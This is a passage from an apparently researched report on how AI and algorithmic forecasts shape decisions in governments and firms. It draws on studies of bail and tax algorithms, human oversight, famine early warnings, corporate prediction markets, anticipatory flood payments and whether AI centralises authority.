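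Protection from blame could therefore make officials follow good advice that they would otherwise be afraid to take, but it could also make them follow bad advice. Albright cites a study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), which found that recommended sentences miscalculated as too high or too low still affected the sentences judges gave. Those recommendations were calculated on simple worksheets that someone could have checked by hand, unlike most recommendations from a large AI model.

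Removing a recommendation can also have a large effect. After US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed release recommendations from its risk tool, its release rate fell by half, according to research by Hausman (2024) that Albright describes. The agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not explain the whole fall. Still, this evidence suggests that an AI system's wording and default options can influence decisions even if its forecasts stay the same.

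Officials in the same office can override advice too often and accept it too readily. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, the judges' release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points once the score crossed the line between a recommendation to release and one to detain. Yet the same judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain. An agency therefore can't tell from the override rate alone whether its staff are supervising the system well. It needs to know whether they override the recommendations that are wrong.

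### Do people and AI decide better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI help usually did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, by 0.23 standard deviations. This is a reason to doubt the common hope that an official and an AI system will correct each other's mistakes.

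When people were more accurate than the AI, combining the two tended to give better results than either alone, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person tended to make its results worse. Combinations lost accuracy mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, and did better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. A post-AGI information system is by definition better than staff at its task, so an agency that uses one for decisions is in the situation where adding staff judgement is least likely to help.

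The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and many of the participants were not professionals. But professionals do not necessarily use advice better. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not make radiologists more likely, on average, to decide correctly unless they also received contextual information about the patient.

The Kickstarter experiment by Csaszar and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since combining the best investor's ranking with the best model's was less accurate than using the model's alone. But the investors never saw the model's predictions, so the result does not show what they would do with its advice. They might follow it, or identify the few projects they knew something useful about.

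Dividing the work between officials and an algorithm can also bring gains that average accuracy doesn't show. In Dakar, officials were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest properties, and they made better use of local information when they met the owner or the property was rented out. Knebelmann and colleagues calculate that if the government especially wants to avoid overtaxing cheap homes, it should let officials value the bottom fifth and use the remote-data algorithm for the rest. This would use the officials' knowledge without letting them override the algorithm where they are usually wrong.

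### Human oversight as a safeguard

Many governments rely on human oversight to make algorithms safe. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require some form of it. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so their overrides often don't improve decisions. He also argues that oversight gives a false sense of security, because a government can adopt a faulty system on the grounds that an official will check it, and then blame the official when something goes wrong.

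Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives should then review the plan before the agency goes ahead. This moves much of the checking from individual decisions to the choice of system. Before relying on engineers to spot bad recommendations, the flood agency would test whether they can, for example by planting known errors in a trial set of files.

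The studies of bail and inspections support Green's first objection, but they do not show that human review is useless. One judge in ten improved on the algorithm, and a reviewer who adds nothing on ordinary cases may still notice that the software has matched a file to the wrong river. People affected by a decision may also need somebody to hear their appeal. But reviewing every recommendation is an expensive way to provide these benefits, and an official who almost always sees correct advice gets little practice at finding mistakes.

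The public may object less to automation than officials fear, at least in taxation. Knebelmann and colleagues showed taxpayers in Dakar hypothetical bills and found that using an algorithm had no significant effect on their willingness to pay. When they explained that the algorithm made the tax fairer, taxpayers modestly preferred it. However, a hypothetical bill is easier to accept than a real one, and people may feel differently about an algorithm deciding whether to jail them.

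One compromise is to let only the most skilled officials override a system, but those officials are hard to identify. Angelova and colleagues had an average of about 610 cases per judge and could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but their estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to show which ones did. A flood agency with 400 proposals a year, many of which it cannot assess for decades, could not rank its engineers this way.

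The agency could instead record the reason for each override and pool the results across staff. If overrides that cite a blocked culvert usually prove right when someone inspects the site, the agency can keep allowing them and add culverts to the system's data. It would also need to check a random sample of the recommendations that engineers accepted, because overrides would reveal only the mistakes they noticed.

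## Why organisations ignore good warnings, and how advance rules release money

When an engineer overrides a recommendation, others can question that decision. But an organisation can receive an accurate warning, believe it and still do nothing without anyone having decided to ignore it, which leaves no decision to question.

### Eleven months of famine warnings

In July 2011 the United Nations began declaring famine in southern Somalia. Around 258,000 people died, according to ENN's *The 2011 famine in Somalia*. The declarations relied on analysis by the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) and the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's monitoring unit for Somalia.

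Both had issued warnings for 11 months, including one in March 2011 that specifically warned of famine. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) describes these warnings as notable for their timing, number and quality. It concludes that, however good the warnings are, preventable food emergencies will probably continue unless somebody has an incentive to act early.

FEWS NET was assessing its own work, but others agreed. In *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, Bailey (2012) wrote that warnings accumulated for a year while the humanitarian system "remained dormant". Bailey argued that donors and agencies could have prevented the slide into starvation by acting sooner.

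*The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013), as summarised by ENN, explains that a timely response needed aid agencies on the ground, access to the people at risk, enough funding, the capacity to run operations, and legal protection for humanitarian work. Southern Somalia did not meet these conditions because there was a war and anti-terrorism laws limited aid. A better forecast would not have changed any of this, and money alone would not have been enough.

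Donors also had reasons to wait. A donor who pays in March for a famine that never arrives has to explain the spending, while one who waits until July shares the blame with everybody else. The briefing *A dangerous delay* therefore urged agencies to act on early warnings without waiting for certainty. In the region's drought of 2017–18, donors did so, adopting a "no regrets" policy and increasing aid before any declaration of famine. But the policy depended on donors' resolve and could lapse with any change of staff or budget, and by late 2022, after another year of warnings, donors were waiting again.

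### Accurate markets that managers closed

Companies ignore forecasts too, even when their own employees make them. In a corporate prediction market, employees bet on questions such as whether a project will finish on time.

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, which makes basic materials. Google let all its employees trade, and 1,465 did, while Koch invited a hand-picked group of 58. The companies offered small prizes or none, and some traders had a stake in looking successful, so there was good reason to expect poor forecasts.

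The markets still did better than the companies' experts. Their mean squared error, which penalises large misses as the Brier score does, was about a quarter lower at Google and Ford and 8–9% lower at Koch. The Ford test was the hardest because the experts' weekly sales forecasts guided purchasing and production. It was also the smallest test, with 78 forecasts, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.104). At Google and Koch, the markets were compared with estimates that an expert had made while setting up the market, perhaps with less effort.

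Some markets did badly. Google's traders were too optimistic about whether projects would finish on time, and people working on a project were more likely to bet on its success. This bias faded as traders gained experience. Ford ran a market on which new car features would appeal to focus groups, and in its first two weeks traders greatly overrated features that had only lukewarm support.

Forecasts sometimes changed what managers did. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and the market forecast a low chance of success. One of Google's leaders joked to staff about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing", then announced changes to the plan. The company filled the post that quarter. Cowgill, who had helped create the markets, and Zitzewitz wanted to test such effects by randomly choosing which goals would have a market, but Google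 had too few goals for a useful experiment.

They also learned of four companies where senior managers shut down or limited a prediction market after it forecast problems with a project. One of the projects became a well-known debacle. Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest several possible motives. An early forecast makes it harder for a chief executive to blame a failure on bad luck. Managers may already know about the problem and want to keep it from staff, especially if optimism keeps people working hard. News of a failing project can also count as inside information, so the company would have to disclose it to shareholders or stop employees from trading on it.

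Google's own market closed in 2011 for a different reason. Its creators had hoped to release it to the public, but American gambling law prevented this, and the project lost support and staff. Dan Schwarz, who launched a second market at Google in 2020, describes both in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*. By late 2022, about 15,000 employees had placed a bet in the second market.

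Schwarz offered this market to the managers who forecast how many computers and how much power and land Google's data centres would need. An error could waste hundreds of millions of dollars or leave important products short of capacity. Most managers accepted that the market would make the forecasts more accurate, but they didn't adopt it. Hundreds of people used the existing forecasts, and the company rewarded managers for making the process transparent, adjustable and compatible with other systems. The process also settled, with little conflict, which parts of Google got scarce capacity. A more accurate forecast would have disrupted that arrangement and brought the managers little benefit.

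A vice-president at Waymo, the self-driving car company, told Schwarz that forecasts of safety measures would help divisions share information. The vice-president considered this a drawback because the division wanted to restrict such information.

This account comes from Schwarz, who wanted the markets to succeed but also accepts some of the blame. The questions in a contest on language models were about Google's own progress. When OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, Schwarz realised that executives had needed forecasts about Google's rivals.

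AI forecasters would remove some of these obstacles. They don't need prizes or a thousand traders, and they can report to a single executive, which keeps the forecast away from staff and investors. But this makes an unwelcome forecast easier to suppress, because fewer people know it exists.

### When governments act on evidence

Officials sometimes fail to act because nobody has told them what works. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested this with Brazilian mayors. At a convention for 1,818 mayors, they invited 881 at random to a 45-minute session on the evidence that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes, and 37.9% of those invited came.

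The researchers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. About 32% of those in the control group were using reminders. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 21 points. Most invited mayors did not attend, so the effect averaged across all invited municipalities was about 4 points.

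Reminder letters are cheap, easy to send and politically harmless, which makes this a favourable case. Some mayors may also have responded more to hearing about the letters than to the evidence that they work. But over a year later, the session had made local officials' beliefs about the letters more accurate, which suggests that the evidence did play a part.

Organisations can fail to use evidence even when they helped to produce it. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 American cities ran 73 randomised trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments test small changes such as a simpler letter about an unpaid fine. City staff helped to design the changes and cleared the legal and political obstacles before each trial began. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) later asked every department involved whether it was using what it had tested, and only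 27% were.

| Result of the trial | Adoption that experts predicted | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| No effect or a negative one | 11% | 25% (4 of 16) |
| Positive, but possibly due to chance | 23% | 25% (6 of 24) |
| Positive and statistically significant | 47% | 30% (10 of 33) |

DellaVigna and colleagues surveyed 118 experts, both researchers and practitioners, who predicted that success would matter far more than it did. Forgetting does not explain the difference, because 14 of the 15 staff who said they remembered a result recalled it correctly.

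Adoption depended most on whether the city already sent the letter or email. Cities adopted the new version in 14 of the 21 trials (67%) that changed an existing message, but in only 6 of the 52 (12%) that introduced a new one. The gap was similar for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, and also appeared between departments of the same city. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it mainly to organisational inertia. An existing letter already has a budget, a schedule and somebody who sends it, so changing the wording is easy, whereas a new letter stops when the trial ends unless somebody sets up those arrangements.

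If the cities had adopted every change that worked, they would have improved the outcomes they were targeting, such as the share of people paying a bill, by an average of 2.70 percentage points, but they achieved 0.89. DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would help adoption, and the employees ranked high priority from leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

The Brazilian and American results are compatible. The Brazilian mayors lacked information, and some acted once they had it, while the American departments had the information but often had no routine for using it. DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found a larger effect in municipalities that were already sending some kind of message, although they note that another explanation could fit the data.

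For the flood agency, this suggests that a forecast will have more effect if it changes something the staff already do. If software reorders next month's dam inspections, the staff only have to follow the new list. If it recommends buying out homeowners, and the agency has never done that, somebody has to create a programme first.

### One better prediction, several decisions

Acting on a forecast often takes several teams, and improving one team's decision can disrupt the others. *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) shows this with a model of two linked decisions.

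Suppose one team at the flood agency decides which valley gets the emergency pumps, and another sends out the crews who run them. The crews leave before they know where the pumps are going. By habit, both teams choose the valley that floods worst in 60% of storms. Pumps and crews together prevent $10 million of damage if both are in the right valley, and nothing otherwise. The habit therefore prevents an average of 0.6 × $10 million = $6 million of damage per storm.

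Now the pump team gets an AI system that always predicts the right valley. The pumps go there every time, but the crews still go to the usual place, so both are in the right valley in only 60% of storms. The average is still $6 million, so the perfect predictions have added nothing.

The agency gains when the pump team tells the crews about each change of plan. If each message costs $0.5 million in rearranged transport, and the plan changes in 40% of storms, the damage prevented minus the cost of messages averages 10 − 0.4 × 0.5 = $9.8 million per storm. In general, suppose the usual choice is right with probability *ρ*, joint success is worth *β* and a message costs *c*. The average return is *ρβ* if there is no prediction or only one team uses it, and rises to *β* − (1 − *ρ*)*c* when the teams coordinate.

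Teams that depend less on each other can gain from a prediction without any redesign. Suppose pumps in the right valley prevent $4 million of damage even without crews, and having crews and pumps in the same place is worth $3 million in any valley. If both start in the wrong valley, moving only the pumps to the right one gives up $3 million and prevents $4 million of damage, for a net gain of $1 million.

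| | Habit | Perfect prediction for the pump team only | Prediction shared with the crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that need each other | $6.0m | $6.0m | $9.8m |
| Teams that can work separately | $5.4m | $5.8m | $6.8m |

The model assumes that both teams want the same result, so it can explain a warning that goes to the wrong people, but not managers who would rather not be warned.

Company surveys are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Half said AI helped them make better decisions, and 80% said it made them more productive. Only 37% said AI had added to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, even though more organisations were using AI on a large scale. The about 6% who reported the largest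 gains were more likely to have redesigned their work around AI.

These answers are respondents' own estimates, and well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and making money. McKinsey also sells advice on this kind of redesign. High operating costs, which limited AI use for about a fifth of respondents, could also explain some of the missing profit. In a 2023 interview published by UX Magazine (2026), Goldfarb argued that internal resistance is often a bigger barrier than the technology.

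### Deciding before the forecast arrives

A trigger rule deals with coordination, and some of the resistance, by settling the argument in advance. Setting one up takes four steps.

The agency first chooses an indicator, such as the forecast height of a river at a particular gauge five days ahead. The indicator should track the harm closely, and nobody who gains from a payment should be able to alter it.

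The organisation then sets the forecast level that releases the money. Staff can test the rule on old forecasts to see how often it would have paid out and how often a flood followed. A level set too low will use up the fund on minor floods, while one set too high will release money only for catastrophes, and perhaps too late to help people prepare.

Most of the work is in agreeing how the money will be provided and paid out. The funder commits a fixed sum, and the agency registers households, decides how much each will get and arranges a way to pay them. At this stage, lawyers can settle questions that would otherwise delay aid during an emergency, such as those that anti-terrorism laws raised in Somalia.

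When the forecast passes the level set in advance, the payment goes out without a minister having to approve it or a donor having to hold a meeting. This takes the decision away from whoever is in office during the flood. An unwelcome forecast is also harder to suppress once an outside body holds the money and has instructions to pay.

The World Food Programme began developing such a scheme in Bangladesh in 2015 with the government and the Red Cross and Red Crescent. Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP’s anticipatory cash transfers* describes how the programme activated it in July 2020, up to four days before one of the most severe floods on record.

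### What early cash achieved

In 2020, some households in Bangladesh received cash about five days before a flood peaked, based on a hydrological forecast. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Dercon and colleagues, 2021) reports that these households were 36% less likely to go a day without eating than households that did not receive the cash, 12% more likely to evacuate and 17% more likely to move their livestock to safety.

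Some benefits were still visible three months later, before conventional aid would normally have arrived. In a robustness check published with the later version of their study, *The Importance of Being Early?*, Pople, Hill and colleagues found clear improvements in life satisfaction and children's food consumption, and clearly smaller asset losses. The effects on adults' food consumption and on borrowing were too small to distinguish from chance.

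Comparing people who got cash with people who didn't doesn't separate the benefit of having money from the benefit of having it early. Pople and colleagues also found that receiving the cash one day sooner brought a small gain in welfare, though the gain was only marginally significant in the 2021 version of their paper.

*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Bangladesh and Nepal that tested timing more directly. Some households received cash within days of a flood, and others received the same assistance months later. Paying early led to overall gains in food security and psychological well-being, rather than just moving the same benefit forward. The trial is the best evidence that releasing money quickly has value of its own, but it doesn't show how quickly a funder could pay without an automatic rule.

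### False alarms and floods that the trigger misses

Paying before a disaster means sometimes paying for one that doesn't happen. Suppose a region has ten severe floods in 100 years, and each early payment costs $1 million and prevents $4 million of harm if a severe flood follows. A cautious estimate would count no benefit if none follows, although poor households would still have the cash.

| Trigger | Severe floods caught | False alarms | Net benefit over 100 years |
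|---|---|---|---|
| Low level | 9 | 9 | $18m |
| High level | 6 | 2 | $16m |
| More accurate forecast | 9 | 2 | $25m |

Half the payments under the low trigger follow false alarms, but that trigger still does more good than the high one. If early cash prevented only $2 million of harm per flood, the low trigger would break even and the high one would gain $4 million, so here too the best threshold depends on the costs.

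The table leaves out two problems. A fund that can afford only one payment a year may make it after a false alarm in June and have nothing left for a real flood in July. Several false alarms in a row may also persuade the funder to withdraw, even if the rule is working as its designers expected. Publishing the expected number of false alarms at the start would make withdrawal less likely.

A correct forecast can still send money to the wrong people, because the trigger measures the river level and not the damage. Insurers call this gap *basis risk*. Suppose the river reaches the trigger level at the gauge, and the scheme pays 1,000 registered households. An embankment keeps 300 of them dry, so 30% of the money goes to households that were not flooded. A small stream with no gauge floods 200 other households, which get nothing and make up 22% of all the flooded households. Predicting the level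 at the gauge more accurately would not fix either problem.

AI could narrow the gap by estimating the depth of water at each house. But few residents could check a model's estimate for their street, whereas anybody can check a reading on a gauge. A developer who updated the model could also change who gets paid without anyone rewriting the rule. The agency could instead keep the simple trigger for most of the fund and hold back a fifth for officials to distribute once they have seen the damage. This money would arrive later, but it could reach the households on the stream.

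### Accuracy or commitment

| Case | Was the information good enough? | What mainly limited action |
|---|---|---|
| Famine in Somalia, 2011 | Yes | Commitment of funds, along with access and legal protection |
| Prediction markets at Google and the four companies that restricted theirs | Mostly | Managers' willingness to use or allow the forecasts |
| Ford's market in car features | No | Accuracy |
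| Tax reminders in Brazil | Yes, but many mayors had not seen it | Access to the evidence |
| Trials in American cities | Yes | Lack of a routine for continuing |
| Flood payments in Bangladesh, 2020 | Yes | Little, because the rule and the money were ready |

Accuracy was the main problem in only one of these cases, Ford's market in car features. A more accurate AI forecaster would probably not have saved many lives in Somalia, where agencies already had 11 months of warning and could not or did not use it. In Bangladesh, even one more day of reliable warning could have helped, because money was already set aside to be released on a forecast.

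## Whether better information moves decisions to the centre

Headquarters can operate a flood trigger from a distance because a gauge can send it the river level as a single number. Much of what the agency's regional offices know is harder to send. A local engineer knows which culvert is blocked, which farmer will lend a tractor and which contractor finishes on time. While only the engineer knows these things, headquarters has a good reason to let the engineer decide. That reason weakens if AI can gather such knowledge and pass it to headquarters. Moving the decisions there too would be a transformation even if people still made all of them, because staff at headquarters would be deciding instead of local engineers.

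### Hayek and the planning debate

In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not plan rationally. If the state owns every factory and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Planners then can't tell whether a tonne of steel is worth more in a bridge or in a ship. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board with enough information could set the prices itself and use them to direct the economy.

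In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek asked where a central planning board would get its information. If one mind had all the facts, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic, but the facts are scattered among millions of people. Besides scientific knowledge, people have what he called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper, for example, makes a living from knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Such knowledge goes out of date quickly, and much of it is tacit, meaning that the people who have it would struggle to put it into words.

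Statistics don't solve the problem, because they lump together things that differ in location or quality. A report that the flood agency has 400 working pumps doesn't show that twenty of them are behind a locked gate.

Hayek accepted that local people also need to know what is happening elsewhere, but thought they could learn enough from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and users all over the world economise without knowing why it rose. The case for leaving decisions to "the man on the spot" therefore depends on the claims that local knowledge won't reach the centre and that local people can get the other information they need from prices.

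AI mainly casts doubt on the claim about local knowledge, though some in the industry don't think it will disprove it. In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines cited Hayek and described productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", in a statement quoted by DBx (2026) on the blog Cafe Hayek. More computing power is not enough to settle the matter. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares the two kinds of planning by computer, but with fixed recipes for turning inputs into outputs. The planners never have to discover a better method or learn from a failed one, so the test leaves out much of the problem Hayek described.

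### A model of headquarters and its managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, modelled what AI would change. The simplest version of their model could describe two café managers and a headquarters. They first agree who will own the cafés. Each then makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they share the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could have joined.

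Nobody receives the full value of their own effort, so everyone does too little, and ownership affects the size of the shortfall. A manager who owns her café could earn something without headquarters, so she gets a larger share of what her effort produces. Headquarters has more reason to invest if it owns both cafés.

Suppose an extra hour of a manager's effort is worth $1 when she works with headquarters and has only her own café's equipment. *Local autonomy*, α, is the fraction of that dollar she could earn alone. The *coordination multiplier*, λ, is how many dollars the same hour is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together, perhaps by buying ingredients jointly.

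In the sharing rule, what a manager and headquarters can produce as a pair has a weight of 1/6, and what the manager can produce alone has a weight of 1/2. What all three produce together has the same weight whoever owns the cafés, so it drops out of the comparison. Under central ownership the manager's remaining incentive is λ/6, because she has no café to fall back on. Under local ownership it is 1/6 + α/2. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

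λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.3, the bar is 1.9, so coordination has to make her hour worth more than $1.90.

Above the bar, central ownership gives both the managers and headquarters more reason to invest, and the total is always higher in the model. Below it, the managers invest less but headquarters invests more, so the total could rise or fall. An organisation below the bar might therefore still do better with central ownership.

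To add Hayek's point to the model, suppose that each café is useless without its manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood, which she can't pass on. If headquarters owns both cafés but only one manager cooperates, it can run only her café, so coordination brings no gain. Central ownership then removes the managers' fallback without giving headquarters any more reason to invest, so local ownership is always better, as Hayek concluded.

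AI changes this result if it makes the knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect it to do so by digitising old records, learning tacit skills from traces of people's work, such as transcripts, and finding patterns no person could find. Headquarters can then own the knowledge along with the café, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

### How much headquarters can handle

Headquarters also needs time to use what it learns. The model represents this with *processing capacity*, K, the number of cafés whose information headquarters can deal with before it has to act. Only those cafés gain from coordination. With N identical managers, central ownership is certain to be better when

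λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For ten managers and α = 0.3, the second bracket is 1 + 0.3 × 11/9, or about 1.37.

| Cafés that headquarters can handle (K) | Bar that λ must clear |
|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 6.8 |
| 5 of 10 | 2.7 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.37 |

If coordination makes effort 50% more valuable, λ is 1.5, which exceeds the threshold only when headquarters can handle all ten cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI is raising K quickly, because models can read more text at once, look up facts in huge collections of data and answer faster.

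The comparison is starker than most real choices, because either headquarters owns everything it can or the managers do. A headquarters able to run only two of the ten cafés could sensibly run those two and leave the other eight to their managers. The model also applies the same λ whether headquarters coordinates two cafés or ten. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate λ or α for any real organisation, so the model is better at showing the direction of AI's effect than its size.

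### Knowledge can travel outward too

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, agrees that AI could centralise power in organisations but argues that it could also decentralise it. A franchise's headquarters also has plenty of tacit knowledge, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already covers many local decisions. With AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain.

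AI could move decisions towards the centre or away from it. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs point out in *Transformative AI and Firms* that a skill stored in an AI model transfers easily between machines, while human tacit knowledge stays dispersed. A café chain could therefore copy such a skill to every café as well as to headquarters.

In the model, giving managers headquarters' skills raises α. With ten cafés and full capacity, increasing α from 0.3 to 0.9 raises the bar from 1.37 to 2.1. At the maximum α of 1, the bar is about 2.2. If the same technology also raises K from 2 to 10, the bar still falls from 6.8 to about 2.2 or less. In this example, more capable managers can't cancel out the effect of a more capable headquarters.

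Goldfarb's point about online platforms is harder to fit into the model. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify provide small sellers with logistics, payments and analytics but leave the business decisions to them. Ten managers form 45 pairs, and negotiating an agreement for each is tedious for people but may be easy for software. If managers can coordinate among themselves, headquarters adds less value by directing them, and λ moves towards 1.

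Goldfarb also expects access to AI to spread quickly, noting that 40% of American adults under 65 used generative AI by late 2024. But access to the same model does not give everyone the same information. If every regional flood office has an excellent AI system but only headquarters has the data from all the regions, headquarters keeps an advantage.

In workshop slides with the same title as their chapter, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) conceded that AI might empower the periphery as much as the centre, but replied that single AI agents were beginning to beat complicated teams of agents. This reply is weak because those results compare ways of arranging software, and a single strong agent could just as easily work for each café.

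How an organisation uses AI may matter more than how capable the AI is. In the model presented in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025), AI that can only advise helps the least knowledgeable people most, because they can solve harder problems without asking an expert. AI that can also work on its own mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people and leads to higher total output. The model covers output and pay, not authority, but a junior engineer with a good AI adviser would have fewer problems to refer to senior colleagues.

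Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several obstacles to centralisation. People still do better at some tasks that depend on touch or on reading a face, and at rare cases with little data. A rover on Mars has to act alone because signals take several minutes to reach it, and a pump crew whose phone mast has flooded has to do much the same. Privacy law and professional licensing can keep decisions local, and people may want a human judge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical obstacles to shrink and conclude that AI will bring much more centralisation, though perhaps not steadily, because local decisions have advantages in turbulent times.

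Their model accounts less well for staff who keep what they know to themselves. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing employees' knowledge through AI, reviews research on why people withhold knowledge. Writing things down for a central store takes effort, and how much this discourages people depends on trust. In one study it cites, monitoring meant to develop employees was associated with more knowledge sharing, while monitoring meant to deter them had no significant effect.

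Local knowledge also needs replacing as conditions change. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises work by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, in which AI agents give people less reason to learn for themselves. Because individual learning adds to what everyone knows, shared knowledge shrinks too. A flood agency that recorded all its engineers' knowledge this year could have outdated records in five years if nobody had kept inspecting the culverts.

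### What has happened in companies

In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to decide when each shop should mix dough, which varieties it should promote, and when it should call in extra staff or hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, a co-founder, said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan." Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991, its system was generating each store's replenishment orders automatically, and managers at headquarters, not in the stores, chose what to stock.

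Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite the growth of large retailers. The four largest had less than 15% of American retail sales in the 1970s and have over 40% today. But market share is a poor measure of how centralised a retailer's decisions are, because a chain of any size can make them at head office or leave them to its shop managers.

Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, measured autonomy directly by surveying manufacturing plants in the United States and Europe. They asked, for example, how much a plant manager could invest without approval from headquarters. They expected information technology to increase autonomy because it helps people find answers themselves, which is how nurses came to diagnose complaints that once required a doctor. They expected communication technology to reduce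 autonomy because it makes it easier to ask someone who knows the answer, which is how ambassadors, who once decided matters up to war and peace, came to take instructions from home.

The survey results fit this idea. Plant managers had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy in firms with enterprise resource planning (ERP), software that combines data on production, orders, stocks and staff. They had about 0.19 standard deviations less in firms with intranets, which connect a firm's sites. Plant managers in a firm with both would therefore have roughly as much autonomy as those in a firm with neither.

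Firms choose their own software, so these differences might have another cause. Bloom and colleagues therefore estimated ERP's effect using each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading ERP company, is based. Firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to have ERP, for reasons that probably had little to do with how they treated their managers. This method gave a larger estimate, although distance predicted adoption less strongly than the researchers would have liked.

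They also checked whether coordination explained the results. If it did, the effects should have been stronger in multinationals, in firms with several lines of business and in plants away from headquarters, but they were not. This is some evidence against Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's case for centralisation, which depends on gains from coordination. It doesn't refute their case, because those gains might appear only when headquarters can process far more information than it could with an intranet.

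*Predictive analytics and centralization of authority* (Labro, Lang and Omartian, 2023) is the study closest to AI, and uses census data on more than 25,000 American manufacturing plants. At plants that made more use of predictive analytics, which forecasts outcomes from data, headquarters delegated less to local managers and had more control over data gathering. These plants also spent less on managers' pay. These findings are associations, and firms that already wanted more control may have been keener to buy the software.

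| Evidence | Technology | Where decisions moved | Does it concern AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs. Fields | Expert system, 1980s | Headquarters | Only in an early, rule-based form |
| Walmart | Satellite links and automatic orders, 1987–91 | Headquarters | No |
| Retail concentration | Information technology in general | Not measured | No |
| Bloom and colleagues | ERP and intranets, 2000–06 | To plants with ERP, to headquarters with intranets | No |
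| Labro and colleagues | Predictive analytics | Headquarters | Partly, as narrow forecasting |

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give one example of a language model that ran a small shop, for the AI company Anthropic in 2025, and failed to make a profit. That trial moved authority from people to a machine, which is a separate issue from how authority is divided among people.

Current AI systems combine the two technologies that Bloom and colleagues separated. The same system can answer a regional engineer's question about soil and summarise for headquarters everything the engineer has written this month. Whether authority moves to headquarters or away from it will therefore depend partly on who gets the system and whose data it can read, and managers at headquarters usually decide both.

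### What carries over to governments

The ambassador lost authority easily because the foreign ministry already had the legal right to give orders. A mayor, by contrast, is elected, has powers set out in law, and often has a separate source of tax revenue. A national flood agency that knew everything about a town's drains still could not order the town to dig them up. But it could make grants conditional on digging, which would give it real authority over the decision even though the town kept formal authority.

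Local officials also have reasons to misreport, whereas in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model headquarters receives the truth once knowledge becomes transferable. If the agency has money for one wall, and two towns face expected damage of $5 million and $4 million a year, the second town can get the wall by reporting $6 million. Company managers exaggerate too, but their results usually appear in the accounts within a year or two, while a flood that exposes a false estimate may not come for thirty years.

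Bloom and colleagues explain a trade-off described by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling. People on the spot have better information but want different things from the people at the top, so centralising a decision makes it less biased but less well informed. AI makes centralising more attractive when the centre can get the facts without relying on local officials. In the Senegalese studies, the remote-data algorithm valued homes better than officials did, but tax inspectors chose audits better than the central formula did. Whether to centralise is therefore likely to depend on the task, even within one ministry.

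Hayek argued that when tin becomes scarce, its higher price leads buyers to use less of it without direction from a central planner. His argument applies poorly to flood defences. A wall that protects one town can push water onto the next town downstream, and the council that builds it sees no price that reflects this harm. The case for a central coordinator is therefore stronger for decisions like this than for the use of tin.

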